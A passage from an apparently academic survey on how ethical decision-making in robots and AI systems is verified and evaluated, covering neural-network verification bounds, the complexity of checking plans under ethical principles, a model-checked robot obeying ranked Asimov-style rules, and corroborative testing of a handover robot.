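Satisfying either clause is enough to make one action preferable to another. Suppose a driver swerves out of the lane to avoid a pedestrian, and the car could take control and hold its course. Holding course is preferable under the first clause and swerving is preferable under the second, so the two actions count as equally good under the principle. A verifier could find such conflicts by searching for pairs of actions that are each preferable to the other, without knowing ethicists' judgments. An ethicist would then have to decide which conflicts are mistakes.

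Anderson and Anderson acknowledge that six cases do not cover everything such a car might face. The Turing test included only eight questions about driving. Six of them came from training and could not reveal the conflict, because the program had fitted its clauses to them.

*A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation* automates a similar search of rules whose conditions can be true to a degree. It translates the rules into a Petri net, a diagram that represents how some facts lead to others, and traces which conclusions can be reached. This exposes missing rules, contradictions, circular reasoning and redundancy. A set of rules could pass all four checks and still recommend things that most people find appalling, so developers would also need to compare its decisions with people's.

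### What a verifier can prove about a neural network

A large network stores its knowledge in millions or billions of numerical weights, and none of them stands for a concept such as "harm". Verifiers can still prove a limited kind of property about its inputs and outputs:

for every *x* in *X*, *f*(*x*) is in *Y*

Here *X* is a precisely defined set of inputs and *Y* is a set of acceptable outputs. For an image classifier, *X* might contain every version of one photograph in which no pixel changes by more than 1%, and *Y* might be the label "pedestrian". *X* contains too many images to test one by one, so the verifier calculates bounds on the network's possible outputs.

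A tiny network shows how this works and why it becomes difficult. Let its output be

*y* = max(0, *x*) − max(0, *x* − 1)

and suppose the aim is to prove that *y* is above 0.4 whenever *x* is between 2 and 3. The first term is then between 2 and 3, and the second between 1 and 2. If the verifier treats them separately, it can conclude only that *y* is between 2 − 2 = 0 and 3 − 1 = 2, which doesn't prove the property. In fact *y* is always exactly 1, but the simple bounds ignore the fact that the two terms rise together.

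The verifier can improve the bounds by splitting the range. For *x* between 2 and 2.5, the terms lie between 2 and 2.5 and between 1 and 1.5, so *y* is at least 0.5. The other half gives the same bound, which completes the proof. Halving the range of one input creates two problems, but halving the ranges of 1,000 inputs creates 2¹⁰⁰⁰. Modern verifiers use tighter bounds and choose carefully what to split, but they can still fail on large networks and wide input sets.

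Developers of these tools compare them every year in the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition. One of the largest networks in its benchmarks up to 2025 is VGG-16, an image classifier with about 138 million parameters. The properties to be verified for VGG-16 cover only limited changes to an image. Most of the other networks are far smaller. Delphi has about 80 times as many parameters as VGG-16, and some language models now have around a trillion.

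Verification at smaller scales is already useful in robotics. Farrell and colleagues describe an underwater vehicle that inspects pipes and cables. Its developers verified the neural networks that pick out objects in sonar images. A similar proof could show that small disturbances do not stop an ethical robot from recognising a person in danger. Proofs about the robot's decision rules assume that its beliefs are correct, and this proof would support that assumption, but only for inputs close to the chosen examples.

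Text is harder to cover with a proof, because sentences with the same meaning can be very different inputs to a network. If each of 12 words in a question has five interchangeable forms, there are 5¹² versions, or about 244 million. A proof covering all of them would still not cover a change from "should I do it?" to "should I refrain?", the kind of change that reversed the chatbots' advice.

If the set of inputs is small enough, a developer can test them all without a special verifier. To check that a hiring adviser gives the same verdict whatever name appears in an application, a developer could combine 1,000 names with 50 applications and run all 50,000 versions. If the system always gives the same output for the same input, passing this test proves the property for those names and applications, but not for any new application. The developer would still need a survey to find out whether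 the verdicts agree with people's views on who deserves the job.

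## Measuring speed: complexity proofs and timing runs

Researchers can evaluate computational efficiency, the third criterion, without specifying right conduct or surveying opinion. They can prove how the number of computing steps grows as the problem gets larger, or run the program on chosen cases and measure how long it takes. The proof covers every case of a given size but doesn't give running times in seconds, which are known only for the cases tested.

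### Counting steps in the worst case

*On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (Stenseke, 2023) introduces computational complexity with the example of a salad bar. Some ingredients taste good separately but terrible together, so a customer who wants the best possible salad has to consider every combination. With *n* ingredients there are 2ⁿ − 1 salads. Thirty ingredients make more than a billion, which would take 34 years to consider at one per second. A faster customer would still face the same number of salads, which is why complexity theory counts steps instead of seconds. It usually counts them for the worst case, the input of a given size that takes the most steps.

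Theorists group yes-or-no questions into classes by the resources needed to answer them:

- P contains the questions that an algorithm can answer in polynomial time, which means that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size, such as *n* or *n*³.
- NP contains the questions for which every "yes" has some evidence that an algorithm can check in polynomial time, although finding the evidence may take far longer.
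- co-NP is the same as NP, except that the evidence supports a "no".
- PSPACE contains the questions that an algorithm can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, even if it needs exponential time.

A question is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and is at least as hard as every other question in it. Nobody has found a polynomial-time algorithm for any question that is complete for NP, co-NP or PSPACE, and most theorists believe none exists.

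### Six principles for judging a plan

Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel used these classes to compare ethical principles in *Moral Permissibility of Action Plans* (2019; surveys usually cite the 2020 journal version). They judge whole plans, because judging each action separately can give the wrong result. For example, that approach would never let a utilitarian robot accept a small loss now for a large benefit later.

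The model describes the world as a set of facts, which the robot's actions and some timed outside events can change. Every fact and action has a numerical moral value, negative if it is bad. The table gives each principle's verdict on two versions of the trolley problem, diverting the trolley and pushing a man into its path. It also gives the complexity of checking a plan.

| Principle | A plan is permissible if | Divert | Push | Checking a plan |
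|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deontological | No action in it is bad in itself | Yes | No | In P |
| Utilitarian | No reachable state is better than its final state | Yes | Yes | PSPACE-complete |
| Do no harm | Leaving out some of its actions would not avoid any harm in its final state | No | No | co-NP-complete |
| Asimovian | No other plan would avoid any harm in its final state | No | No | PSPACE-complete |
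| Do no instrumental harm | No harm in its final state is a means to a goal | Yes | No | co-NP-complete |
| Double effect | No action is bad in itself, the goals include something good and nothing bad, no harm is a means, and the final state is good overall | Yes | No | co-NP-complete |

The deontological check is quick because somebody has already labelled every action as good, bad or neutral, so the program only has to read the labels once.

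The do-no-harm check is harder. Suppose a care robot prepares lunch for a patient with a nut allergy, and someone has already put out a soup that contains nuts. The robot plans to replace the soup with a safe one and put nuts on the salad and on the dessert. The patient eats everything and falls ill. To judge the plan, a checker has to find out whether the patient would have stayed well if the robot had left out some of its actions.

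| Replace soup | Nuts on salad | Nuts on dessert | Patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Ill |
| Yes | Yes | No | Ill |
| Yes | No | Yes | Ill |
| Yes | No | No | Well |
| No | Yes | Yes | Ill |
| No | Yes | No | Ill |
| No | No | Yes | Ill |
| No | No | No | Ill |

Only one of the eight versions avoids the harm, but that is enough to make the plan impermissible. A checker that left out one action at a time, or that compared the plan only with doing nothing, would miss that version.

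Each further action doubles the number of versions. The times below assume a computer that checks a billion versions per second.

| Actions in the plan | Versions | Time to check them all |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | About a millionth of a second |
| 30 | About 1.1 billion | About 1 second |
| 50 | About 1.1 × 10¹⁵ | 13 days |
| 60 | About 1.2 × 10¹⁸ | 37 years |

A cleverer checker could often skip most of the versions, but no checker is likely to be fast on every plan. Lindner and colleagues show this by translating 3SAT, a logic puzzle, into a plan. The puzzle is to decide whether some choice of true or false for each variable satisfies every condition in a list. In the plan, each variable has an action that makes it true, and leaving out the action keeps it false. The robot can avoid the harm only by choosing values that satisfy every condition. A fast do-no-harm checker would therefore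 also solve 3SAT quickly, and 3SAT is NP-complete.

The utilitarian and Asimovian principles require comparing the robot's plan with every alternative, including plans that share no actions with it. A better plan may be exponentially long, so it cannot always serve as evidence that is quick to check. The e-puck's consequence engine avoided this search by looking only a few seconds ahead, so it could miss a rescue that required a longer plan.

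### Is a perfect moral machine impossible?

These results depend on how the researchers define the problem. As Stenseke and Balkenius point out in *Assessing the Time Efficiency of Ethical Algorithms* (2022), Reynolds (2005) found that both consequentialism and deontology need exponential time in the worst case, whereas Lindner and colleagues found deontology easy. The two analyses probably describe different tasks. Reading a label that marks an action as a lie takes one step, but working out whether a misleading remark counts as a lie could take many.

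Stenseke's later analysis, dated 2024 in surveys, covers many more of these tasks, including predicting the effects of actions, applying general rules, anticipating other agents' strategies and learning virtues from experience. Most of them are intractable, and for some no algorithm can give an answer in every case, so Stenseke concludes that "perfect moral machines are impossible".

The conclusion concerns machines that always do exactly what a theory prescribes. A designer can instead accept an approximation, and many intractable problems have fast algorithms that guarantee a result within a fixed distance of the best one. Approximation suits some principles better than others. A utilitarian might accept a plan with 95% of the greatest possible benefit, but it is unclear what "95% free of avoidable harm" would mean.

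### The same puzzle with and without a train crash

In *Moral Planning*, a master's project supervised by Lindner and Mattmüller, Benninger (2018) measured how long do-no-harm checks take in practice. The test problems were versions of Sokoban, a game in which the player pushes crates onto marked squares. Benninger added a cat that the player could run over and, in some puzzles, a railway line with a train.

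An ordinary planner solved the third puzzle in five steps, but its solution killed the cat. The solution without avoidable harm took 22 steps. The fourth puzzle was the same except for a train crash that the player could not prevent, and its solution also took 22 steps. One method, which checked only complete solutions, needed 0.2 seconds for the third puzzle and 851 seconds for the fourth. Three methods that also checked unfinished plans had not solved the fourth puzzle after an hour.

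The crash accounts for the difference in running time. If a plan ends without harm, the checker can approve it at once. In the fourth puzzle, the checker had to confirm that the crash would still happen in all 2²² = 4,194,304 versions of the final plan. It checked roughly 5,000 versions per second, and at that rate a plan with eight more steps would take about two and a half days.

The same program can therefore have a fast average and a bad worst case. Suppose a robot makes 1,000 plans, of which 999 take 0.2 seconds to check and one takes 851 seconds. The average is about 1.1 seconds, but the robot spends 14 minutes checking the slowest plan. A timing run on 100 plans picked at random from a large set with the same proportions would include no slow plans about 90% of the time. The slow plans are also likely to be the morally difficult ones, because in a dilemma every option usually ends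 in some harm.

A worst-case result can also make a system look less practical than it is. At Benninger's rate, a checker would check every version of a ten-step plan in about a fifth of a second. Membership in P does not guarantee a timely answer either. *Computability, Complexity, Consistency and Controllability* (2021) points out that even a tractable ethical computation may take too long for the decision at hand.

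### Counting the cost of learned rules

Stenseke and Balkenius tested three simple algorithms and counted steps, so their results do not depend on the speed of the computer. They simulated ten situations, each with a set of actions whose consequences were worth between −40 and +40. The algorithms had to learn these values by trying the actions over 300 decisions.

- ConsExplore tries every action in a situation, then compares all the recorded values each time it has to decide.
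- ConsExploit repeats any action it has found to have a positive value, even if a better one exists.
- ConsExploreDeo explores in the same way as ConsExplore, then saves the best action as a rule for that situation.

ConsExploit was much faster than ConsExplore but produced merely satisfactory outcomes. ConsExploreDeo found the same best actions as ConsExplore in one-twentieth of the time, which suggests that an agent can use rules to store the results of earlier calculations.

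The size of the saving depends on the set-up. The same ten situations kept returning and their values never changed, so every saved rule could be reused and stayed correct. If most situations were new, ConsExploreDeo could rarely use its saved rules. The step count also leaves out the harm done during learning, since an algorithm that tries every action will try the one worth −40. Stenseke and Balkenius recommend this kind of exploration only where no action has a devastating consequence.

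### Speed against accuracy

Loreggia and colleagues (2018) studied an agent that has to reconcile a user's preferences with a set of ethical priorities. They represent the preferences as one CP-net and the priorities as another. *When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules?* (2022) defines a CP-net as a compact graph of conditional preferences, such as "if the patient is asleep, a silent reminder is better than a spoken one, other things being equal".

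In *Building Ethically Bounded AI* (2018), the agent follows the user's preferences if the distance between the two networks is below a threshold. Otherwise, it goes down the user's list of preferred decisions until it finds one within a second threshold of the ethical priorities.

Computing the exact distance between networks would require comparing the complete rankings they imply. Ten yes-or-no features give 1,024 possible outcomes and 523,776 pairs of outcomes, and each extra feature roughly quadruples the number of pairs. Loreggia and colleagues therefore use a faster approximation. An approximation needs to be tested for both speed and accuracy, and Zhong and colleagues report that the evaluation measured computation time and error rate.

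The errors matter most near the threshold. If the threshold is 0.20 and the exact distance is 0.22, an estimate of 0.18 would let the agent follow preferences that it should have overridden. But even an exact distance would show only how far the user's preferences are from the stated priorities, not whether those priorities are right.

Timing runs can give some idea of how computing time grows if researchers keep enlarging the problem. *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* does this for the rehabilitation robot. It measures how the extra computing needed to enforce the rules increases with their number and size, going well beyond what a real robot was expected to need. This trend is useful for planning, but a different set of rules of the same size could still take much longer.

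### Two kinds of proof under one name

Zhong and colleagues list the work of Lindner and colleagues under formal methods, alongside the model checking of the consequence engine. Dennis and colleagues proved that a particular program follows its rule, while Lindner and colleagues proved how hard it is to answer a question about plans, a result that doesn't depend on any robot being built. A program could obey its principle and still be too slow to use. A checker that approves every plan would need only one step, but it would wrongly approve the impermissible ones.

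The term "model checking" can add to the confusion. *Towards Contrastive Explanations for Comparing the Ethics of Plans* (2020) describes how Lindner and colleagues also use model checking to judge plans. As in HERA, it is part of the decision and does not verify the software.

People also write complexity proofs by hand, so the proofs can contain small mistakes. In the printed proof for the do-no-harm principle, one action should remove the harm when every condition is satisfied, but the proof gives the harmful value as its effect. Changing one symbol fixes the argument, and the result still holds.

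Benninger's project has a more serious gap between proof and working program. The algorithm is proved to reject every impermissible plan, but the planning software turned each move into a separate action tied to particular squares. If the checker left out an early move, the player was on the wrong square for the later ones, so the software skipped those too. The checker could then overlook a version of the plan that avoided the harm and approve a plan that broke the principle. A better encoding fixed this in a small example but increased the preparation time from 0.07 to 32.9 seconds. Benninger therefore ran the timing tests with the original encoding, so the times are for a checker that could approve a harmful plan.

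## A robot controller checked by both model checking and experiment

The proofs about the do-no-harm checker and the Java consequence engine shared a weakness, since each concerned something slightly different from the program actually used. Bremner, Dennis and colleagues (2019) tried to narrow this gap in *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots*. They designed a robot's ethical software so that a tool could automatically translate its decision rules for a model checker, and they ran the same kind of rules on a physical robot.

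### The ethical layer

The robot's ordinary controller has three layers. The top layer sets goals, such as fetching a drink. The middle layer divides each goal into tasks, such as walking to the fridge, and the bottom layer turns tasks into movements. Bremner and colleagues put an ethical layer between the middle and bottom layers, where it can replace a task before the robot acts on it.

In their test, every task is a place to walk to. An arena contains two objects, A and B, and A is dangerous. A second robot stands in for a person. About once a second, the ethical layer goes through these steps:

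1. It receives the ordinary controller's proposals, which are to walk to A or to walk to B.
2. The simulation module predicts where the robot and the person would end up in each case. It assumes that the person walks straight towards one of the objects, does not know which is dangerous, and stops half a metre from the robot.
3. The ethical decision module checks the predictions. If every proposal would leave the person too close to danger, it calls the planner.
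4. The planner adds three points on the person's predicted path where the robot could get in the way. One is the earliest point that the robot can reach in time, and the other two are further along.
5. The simulation module predicts the outcomes for the new points, and the decision module picks the best of the five tasks.

A recorder, which Bremner and colleagues call an ethical black box, logs the positions, options, predictions and beliefs at each step, along with the rule behind each choice.

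The planner lets the robot take the initiative. A layer that could only veto proposals might reject both A and B, but it could not propose stepping into the person's way.

### One choice under the ranked rules

The decision module compares tasks by Asimov's three laws, in order, followed by one of two rules that Bremner and colleagues added:

- **Law 1**: keep the person away from danger.
- **Law 2**: obey the person's orders.
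- **Law 3**: keep the robot away from danger.
- **Rule 4a**, if the person is far from danger: prefer the task with the longer wait before the person arrives.
- **Rule 4b**, if the person is close to danger: prefer the task with the shorter walk.

A longer wait leaves more room for errors in the predicted travel times. A shorter walk reduces the risk that the robot falls over.

Each law has a threshold. If two tasks both meet it, they count as equal under that law, and the module compares them under the next one. If at least one falls short, the module chooses the task with the better value. For a predicted distance from danger *d* and a threshold θ, the module in effect compares the tasks by min(*d*, θ).

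Suppose the person is walking towards A and nobody has given the robot an order, so Law 2 does not apply. Two of the planner's interception points have these predictions:

| Prediction | Point 1 | Point 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Person's final distance from danger | 1.9 m | 1.6 m |
| Robot's final distance from danger | 1.4 m | 1.1 m |
| Robot's wait before the person arrives | 2 s | 12 s |

If the threshold for both distances is 1.5 metres, the points are equal under Law 1. Both fall short under Law 3, and the robot chooses point 1 because 1.4 metres is better than 1.1. If the threshold is 1 metre, the points are equal under both laws, so the robot applies Rule 4a and chooses point 2.

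These predictions are invented, but Bremner and colleagues used both thresholds, and their robot made the corresponding choice each time. They acknowledge that the thresholds are part of the robot's ethics, and argue that people can at least inspect and interpret them. A proof that the robot applies the rules in the right order does not show whether one metre is far enough from danger.

### Why the single score had to go

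The group had already built two versions of this robot. Winfield (2015), in *Towards ethical robots*, explains that they replaced the e-pucks with NAO robots because e-pucks are not ideal for research on interaction with people. Vanderelst rebuilt the consequence engine from the ground up for the new machines. In the version that Vanderelst and Winfield published, each task receives a single score *D*:

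*D* = *E* + 0.75 × *O* if *H* > 0.75, and *D* = *H* otherwise

*H* is the predicted safety of the person and *E* is the predicted safety of the robot, both from 0 to 1. *O* is 1 if the robot obeys an order, −1 if it disobeys and 0 if there is no order.

When no harm threatens the person, the weight of 0.75 gives the law of obedience priority over the law of self-preservation. A robot that obeys an order to walk into certain danger scores 0 + 0.75 = 0.75, while one that disobeys and stays perfectly safe scores 1 − 0.75 = 0.25. With any weight below 0.5, the robot would score higher by disobeying.

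In some situations the formula also gets Law 1 wrong. Suppose the person orders the robot to B and then walks towards A, and the robot can stop them only by standing 25 centimetres from A. Vanderelst and Winfield's equations give these scores:

| Task | Person's safety *H* | Robot's safety *E* | Order | Score *D* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go to B | 0.08 | About 1 | Obeyed | 0.08 |
| Block the person | 0.99 | 0.5 | Disobeyed | 0.5 − 0.75 = −0.25 |

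The robot would go to B and let the person walk into danger. Vanderelst and Winfield's experiments did not reveal this, presumably because their robot could always intercept the person further from the table.

A search of all possible cases would have found the problem, but arbitrary numerical values tend to make such a search infinite or very large. Bremner and colleagues give this as one reason for abandoning the single score. They also found a single number hard for people to interpret, though they accept that it is quicker to compute and easier to tune.

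The ranked rules avoid the problem because they do not need the distances themselves. For each law, they depend only on which of two tasks is better, or whether neither is. Comparing two tasks under the three laws therefore has 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 possible results. The walk, the wait and whether the person is close to danger each have two possible results, which makes 216 combinations. The ranked rules also handle the case in the table correctly, because blocking the person is the better task under Law 1 and the module never reaches the order.

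Bremner and colleagues also separated the ethical reasoning from the rest of the program. Dennis and colleagues had noted that the e-puck software tightly coupled this reasoning with the ordinary selection of actions. Bremner and colleagues say it is difficult to extract an accurate model from Python code embedded in a larger Python program, so they wrote BDIPython, a library for building BDI agents in Python, and used it for the decision module. They chose Python because roboticists already use it, whereas few know the specialised languages for BDI agents.

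### What the model checker proved

A parser automatically converts the module's beliefs and rules into data structures that AJPF can run. This places some restrictions on the programmer. For example, the part of a rule that carries out a decision cannot contain loops or "if" statements. AJPF also does not calculate distances. Instead, whenever the module has to determine which of two tasks is better under a law, AJPF tries every possible answer.

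The proof is about a translation of the Python program, so it applies to the program itself only if the translation is correct. For full assurance, Bremner and colleagues recommend a checker that works directly on Python.

They checked the version of the module that handles a person's order. Let *y* ≺₁ *x* mean that task *y* is better than task *x* under Law 1, and likewise for the other laws. The properties they describe are

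□(*chosen*(*x*) → ¬(*y* ≺₁ *x*))

□(*chosen*(*x*) ∧ *y* ≺₂ *x* → *x* ≺₁ *y*)

□(*chosen*(*x*) ∧ *y* ≺₃ *x* → *x* ≺₁ *y* ∨ *x* ≺₂ *y*)

The robot never chooses a task if another is better for the person. It chooses a less obedient task only if that task is better for the person, and a task more dangerous to itself only if that task is better for the person or more obedient.

| | Two tasks | Three tasks |
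|---|---|---|
| Law 1 property | 43 seconds | 64 hours 10 minutes |
| Law 2 property | 48 seconds | 72 hours 33 minutes |
| Law 3 property | 52 seconds | 76 hours 19 minutes |
| States | 1,192 | 1,708,076 |

All the proofs ran on an ordinary desktop computer, and AJPF found no fault in the rules. Bremner and colleagues stopped their first attempt at the check with three tasks after a week, and the check succeeded only after they added assumptions. Three tasks form three pairs, and if the results for each pair can vary independently, there are about 2.5 million combinations instead of 216.

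They also wanted to prove that the module eventually chooses some task, because a module that never chose one would satisfy all three properties above while the robot stood still and let the person walk into danger. AJPF quickly found a counterexample. BDIPython picks a task only if it beats every other task, and in some of the combinations AJPF tried, no task did. For example, task 1 could beat task 2, task 2 could beat task 3, and task 3 could beat task 1.

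Real distances cannot form such a circle. Bremner and colleagues therefore restricted AJPF to results with two features:

- **Transitivity**: if *x* is better than *y* and *y* is better than *z*, then *x* is better than *z*.
- **Antisymmetry**: two different tasks are never each better than the other.

Comparing three tasks under one law can give 27 sets of results, but only 19 of them are transitive. Applying the restrictions to every comparison cut the 2.5 million combinations to fewer than 500,000. AJPF could then prove the three properties, and it took about three days to prove that the module always chooses a task.

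The proofs with three tasks now depended on the restrictions, so the restrictions had to be justified too. In their supplementary material, Bremner and colleagues prove informally that the module's comparisons are transitive and antisymmetric if distances and times behave as expected. The thresholds suggest a shorter argument. Each law assigns a task a single number, such as min(*d*, θ), and an ordering by numbers cannot contain a cycle. The module ranks tasks by the number for Law 1, breaks ties by the number for Law 2, and so on, as a dictionary orders words by first letter and then by second. This combined ranking cannot contain a cycle either.

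The informal proof also assumes that no two tasks have the same distance or time. If the two best tasks tied on every measure, neither would beat the other, and the module would choose nothing. Exact ties are unlikely when the positions come from cameras, but a planner that rounded times to whole seconds could produce them. Bremner and colleagues leave removing this assumption to future work. They also point to a method for monitoring such assumptions while a robot runs, so that it can react if one fails.

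The proof covers three tasks, while the robot compared five. Bremner and colleagues consider three sufficient because the planner adds three, but the module compares these with the two original proposals. Five tasks form ten pairs, with roughly 4 × 10²⁰ combinations before any restrictions, far too many to search. A short argument can extend the Law 1 property to any number of tasks. The chosen task has to beat every other task, and it cannot beat one that is better under Law 1. But this argument applies only to the rule on paper, and the code could still implement it wrongly for five tasks.

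The printed formulas also contain mistakes. The comparison in the Law 1 formula is reversed, and the Law 3 formula confuses the person's danger with the robot's. A correct module would fail the printed Law 1 formula and trivially satisfy the Law 3 one. AJPF presumably checked formulas that match the descriptions in the text. Readers can look into this using the verification files, which Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2019) published under an open licence in a data collection with the same title as the paper.

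### Five experiments with two robots

The experiments used the same kind of arena, overhead cameras and pair of NAO robots as Vanderelst and Winfield's. The ethical robot walked at about 4 centimetres per second and the stand-in at about 2. The team collected the results in December 2017, according to the record of the archived data, *Verifiable autonomy* (Bremner, 2019).

Four of the experiments repeated those of Vanderelst and Winfield with small changes and with rules 4a and 4b switched off. The fifth had both rules switched on.

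| Experiment | "Person" | Robot's initial goal | What the robot did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-preservation | Stood still | A, its own goal | Went to B |
| Obedience | Stood still | A, by order | Went to A |
| Rescue | Walked towards A | B, its own goal | Blocked the person, then went to B |
| Rescue and obedience | Walked towards A | A, by order | Blocked the person, then went to A |
| Rescue with the extra rules | Walked towards A | B, its own goal | Blocked the person closer to A, then went to B |

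Bremner and colleagues report no failures, but they describe only one trial of each experiment. They call this trial representative of several but do not say how many, so their results cannot establish an upper limit on the robot's failure rate.

With the recorder, a trial can provide evidence of why the robot moved as well as how, at least in the situations that the researchers staged. The log for the rescue experiment shows that the robot rejected A, B and the furthest interception point because each would have let the person get too close to danger. It then chose between the two remaining points by its own distance from danger.

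The trials also revealed errors in the robot's predictions. In the rescue experiment, the simulation module predicted travel times incorrectly, and the robot approached the person from the side instead of meeting them on their path. The rescue still succeeded because the robot replanned every second. In the fifth experiment, rule 4a led the robot to choose a later interception point, and it reached the person's path in time to wait there. This made the interception more accurate but also much closer to A, which would have left less room for a second attempt if the first had failed.

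### What each check covered

The table compares the two checks for each part of the system.

| Part | Model checking | Experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Order of the laws | Every combination of results for two tasks, and every consistent one for three | Five situations |
| Distances and thresholds | Not covered, because AJPF supplied the results of comparisons | Two settings of the danger thresholds |
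| Simulation module | Not covered | One arena, with errors in travel times |
| Planner | Not covered | Three rescues |
| Walking | Not covered | Covered |
| Robot's own senses | Not covered | Mostly not covered, because cameras supplied the positions |
| Response of a real person | Not covered | Not covered |

The paper's printed definition of the threshold comparisons has the signs reversed, a fault that the proof alone would miss. A robot programmed this way would prefer the task that takes the person closest to danger. The first rescue trial would expose the mistake, but AJPF would still prove all three laws because it takes the result of each comparison as given and does not check the distances behind it.

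Experiments alone could miss a fault in a rarely used part of the rules. The module has two copies of the ranking, one for when the person is close to danger and one for when they are not. If a programmer had swapped Laws 2 and 3 in the first copy, the robot would protect itself by refusing some orders. The obedience experiment would probably not reveal this, because the person stood still at a safe distance and the extra rules were off. The fifth experiment used both copies but involved no order. AJPF would find the fault in less than a minute with two tasks.

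The two checks also examined slightly different versions of the module. The AJPF proof covers the module with both an order from the person and rules 4a and 4b switched on. None of the five experiments used both, since the two with an order had those rules switched off and the one with the rules on had no order. The differences are small because the extra rules only break ties.

Neither check tested whether the robot could recognise hazards or understand speech, because Bremner and colleagues told it which object was dangerous and whether its goal counted as an order. The stand-in again stopped automatically when the ethical robot came close, whereas a real person might wait for the robot to leave and then carry on towards A. Nor did either check test whether the robot would notice this and return in time.

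Neither check shows that the laws are a good guide to conduct. Bremner and colleagues used Asimov's laws because the laws are familiar and simple, and they explicitly do not endorse them. They note that if two people are in danger and the robot can save only one, the laws don't determine which person to save. They describe their machine as "what is believed to be the first formally verified ethical robot", and add in a footnote that this applies to a simple laboratory scenario. It would be more accurate to say that they verified the robot's ethical decision rules.

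A robot for a home or a hospital would need a more capable planner. The existing one relies on a shortcut that works when a person is walking in a straight line towards a known danger, and Bremner and colleagues accept that it does not generalise well. They suggest replacing it with a machine-learning method that searches for promising plans. Such a search needs an overall score for each plan, so it would bring back the kind of number they had removed from the decision module. The robot could still use the ranked rules to make the final choice, and the proof about them would still apply. But it could choose only among the plans the search had found. If the score led the planner to miss the one plan that would save the person, the robot could let them come to harm without breaking any property that AJPF had proved.

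## Proofs and experiments combined in other systems, and the reasons for it

Bremner and colleagues mostly applied model checking and experiments to different parts of their robot, so the results were unlikely to conflict. Webster, Western and colleagues (2016), in *A Corroborative Approach to Verification and Validation of Human–Robot Teams*, instead used three techniques to estimate the same quantity. If the estimates differed, they looked for mistakes in the models or requirements behind them.

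### Three estimates of one success rate

The robot in the study, BERT 2, has a humanoid upper body and helps a person assemble a table. The study covers the handover of a table leg. BERT 2 picks up the leg, holds it out and uses its sensors to judge whether the person is looking at the leg, has a hand on it and is pulling. It should let go only if all three are true. BERT 2 follows safety requirements and does not weigh ethical principles, but the method would work the same way for a robot that did.

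In a factory, at least 95% of handovers would have to succeed. For a research laboratory, Webster and colleagues set the requirement at 60%. They estimated the success rate in three ways:

- The model checker PRISM calculated the probability of success in a model of about 300 lines, which they wrote by hand.
- A simulator ran the robot's real control code with a simulated body and a simulated person.
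- Ten volunteers, after some practice, each took the leg from the real robot ten times.

| Technique | First result | After corrections |
|---|---|---|
| Model checking | 99.9995% | 88.0% |
| Simulation | 80% (80 of 100) | 87.8% (439 of 500) |
| Experiments | 88% (88 of 100) | Not repeated |

PRISM's first figure was so high because the model could fail only by timing out. The modelled person always behaved correctly, and if a sensor gave a false reading, the robot retried for up to 100 seconds.

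In the simulator, the leg sometimes slipped out of the robot's hand, a possibility the model left out. Before recruiting volunteers, Webster and colleagues had the real robot pick up and carry the leg 100 times, and its grip failed three times. The model should therefore have included slipping, but slips were far more common in the simulator than with the real robot.

The trials with volunteers revealed two more causes of failure. In the 98 trials in which the grip held, the robot failed to sense the person's pull seven times and their hand three times. Webster and colleagues adjusted the simulator until it produced similar errors at similar rates.

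The PRISM model was harder to correct. Entering the measured sensor error rates left the success rate at almost 100%. These rates were the share of handovers in which a sensor failed, but the model applied them to each reading, and a robot that can take many readings will soon get a good one. Limiting each sensor to one reading per handover reduced the success rate to 90.0%. Adding grip failures and a rare software crash reduced it to 88.0%.

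### What the agreement is worth

The final PRISM result is the product of four success rates, for sensing the pull, sensing the hand, keeping hold of the leg and avoiding a crash:

0.929 × 0.969 × 0.98 × 0.998 ≈ 0.880

The first three rates come from the volunteers' trials, and the fourth comes from the simulator. The model therefore recombines failures the experimenters had already counted and could hardly have produced a figure far from 88%. The simulator's agreement is also weak evidence, because Webster and colleagues set the simulated person's gentlest pull by trial and error to match the observed failures. They acknowledge that the close match overstates the simulator's accuracy.

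The reported average for the three techniques is 87.9% ± 0.1%. The ±0.1% measures how closely the techniques agree, not the uncertainty in the robot's success rate. If the 100 trials were independent, the 95% confidence interval for that rate is 80% to 93% (Wilson's method). The whole interval is below the factory's requirement of 95%, so the trials alone were enough to show that the robot did not meet it.

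The combination was more useful for finding faults. In one of the 500 simulated handovers, the control program crashed because it could not connect to part of the motion-planning software in time. If the real robot crashed at the same rate, 100 trials would have only an 18% chance of showing it. The model checker could not have found the crash either, because the model did not include it. Webster and colleagues accept that the crash may never happen on the real robot, where the load on the computer is different.

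The results were less informative about an important safety requirement, that the robot must not let go if the person is not ready. PRISM calculated a probability of 1 that the robot would meet it, and the simulator recorded 53 passes in 53 cases. Webster and colleagues point out that the volunteers were ready every time, so their trials provided no evidence. The other two results are also weak, because the modelled and simulated people were always ready too. The simulator's 53 cases are presumably the 53 runs in which the sensors failed to detect a pull or a hand.

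None of the three techniques seems to have covered the dangerous case, in which a person looks away or loosens their grip and the sensors fail to detect it. Webster and colleagues set the probability of this error to zero because it had not occurred in the trials, but it could not have occurred there, since the volunteers were always ready. They had deliberately restricted the study to typical use by a cooperative person.

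Other teams have since combined techniques in similar ways. Farrell and colleagues describe a robot arm for capturing space debris. Its developers proved some of its properties in advance and used monitors to check others while it ran. They deliberately introduced faults, and the monitors detected them. Tests on physical hardware also revealed limitations in cases where the system had appeared to meet its requirements in simulation.

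*Autonomous Robotic Swarms* (2025) applies the corroborative approach to a group of robots working in a public cloakroom. Its formal models describe the swarm as a whole and use data from simulations. The data make the models more realistic but can also introduce the simulator's errors into them, so agreement between the models and the simulations is weaker evidence than if the two were independent.

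### A logic engine that filters a learner's actions

One option for a system that learns is to leave the learned part unverified and prove something about a smaller component that limits what the system can do. In *A Normative Supervisor for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues add such a component to an agent that has learned to play the arcade game Pac-Man from rewards. Pac-Man moves through a maze, eating food pellets and avoiding ghosts. After it eats a special pellet, the ghosts become "scared" and it can eat them for extra points. The "vegan" version forbids eating ghosts.

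The agent has learned to estimate the total future reward of each move. Before it chooses, the supervisor does the following:

1. It translates the positions of Pac-Man and the ghosts into logical facts.
2. A theorem prover combines these facts with the written norms and works out which moves are forbidden or obligatory.
3. The supervisor removes the moves that would violate a norm.
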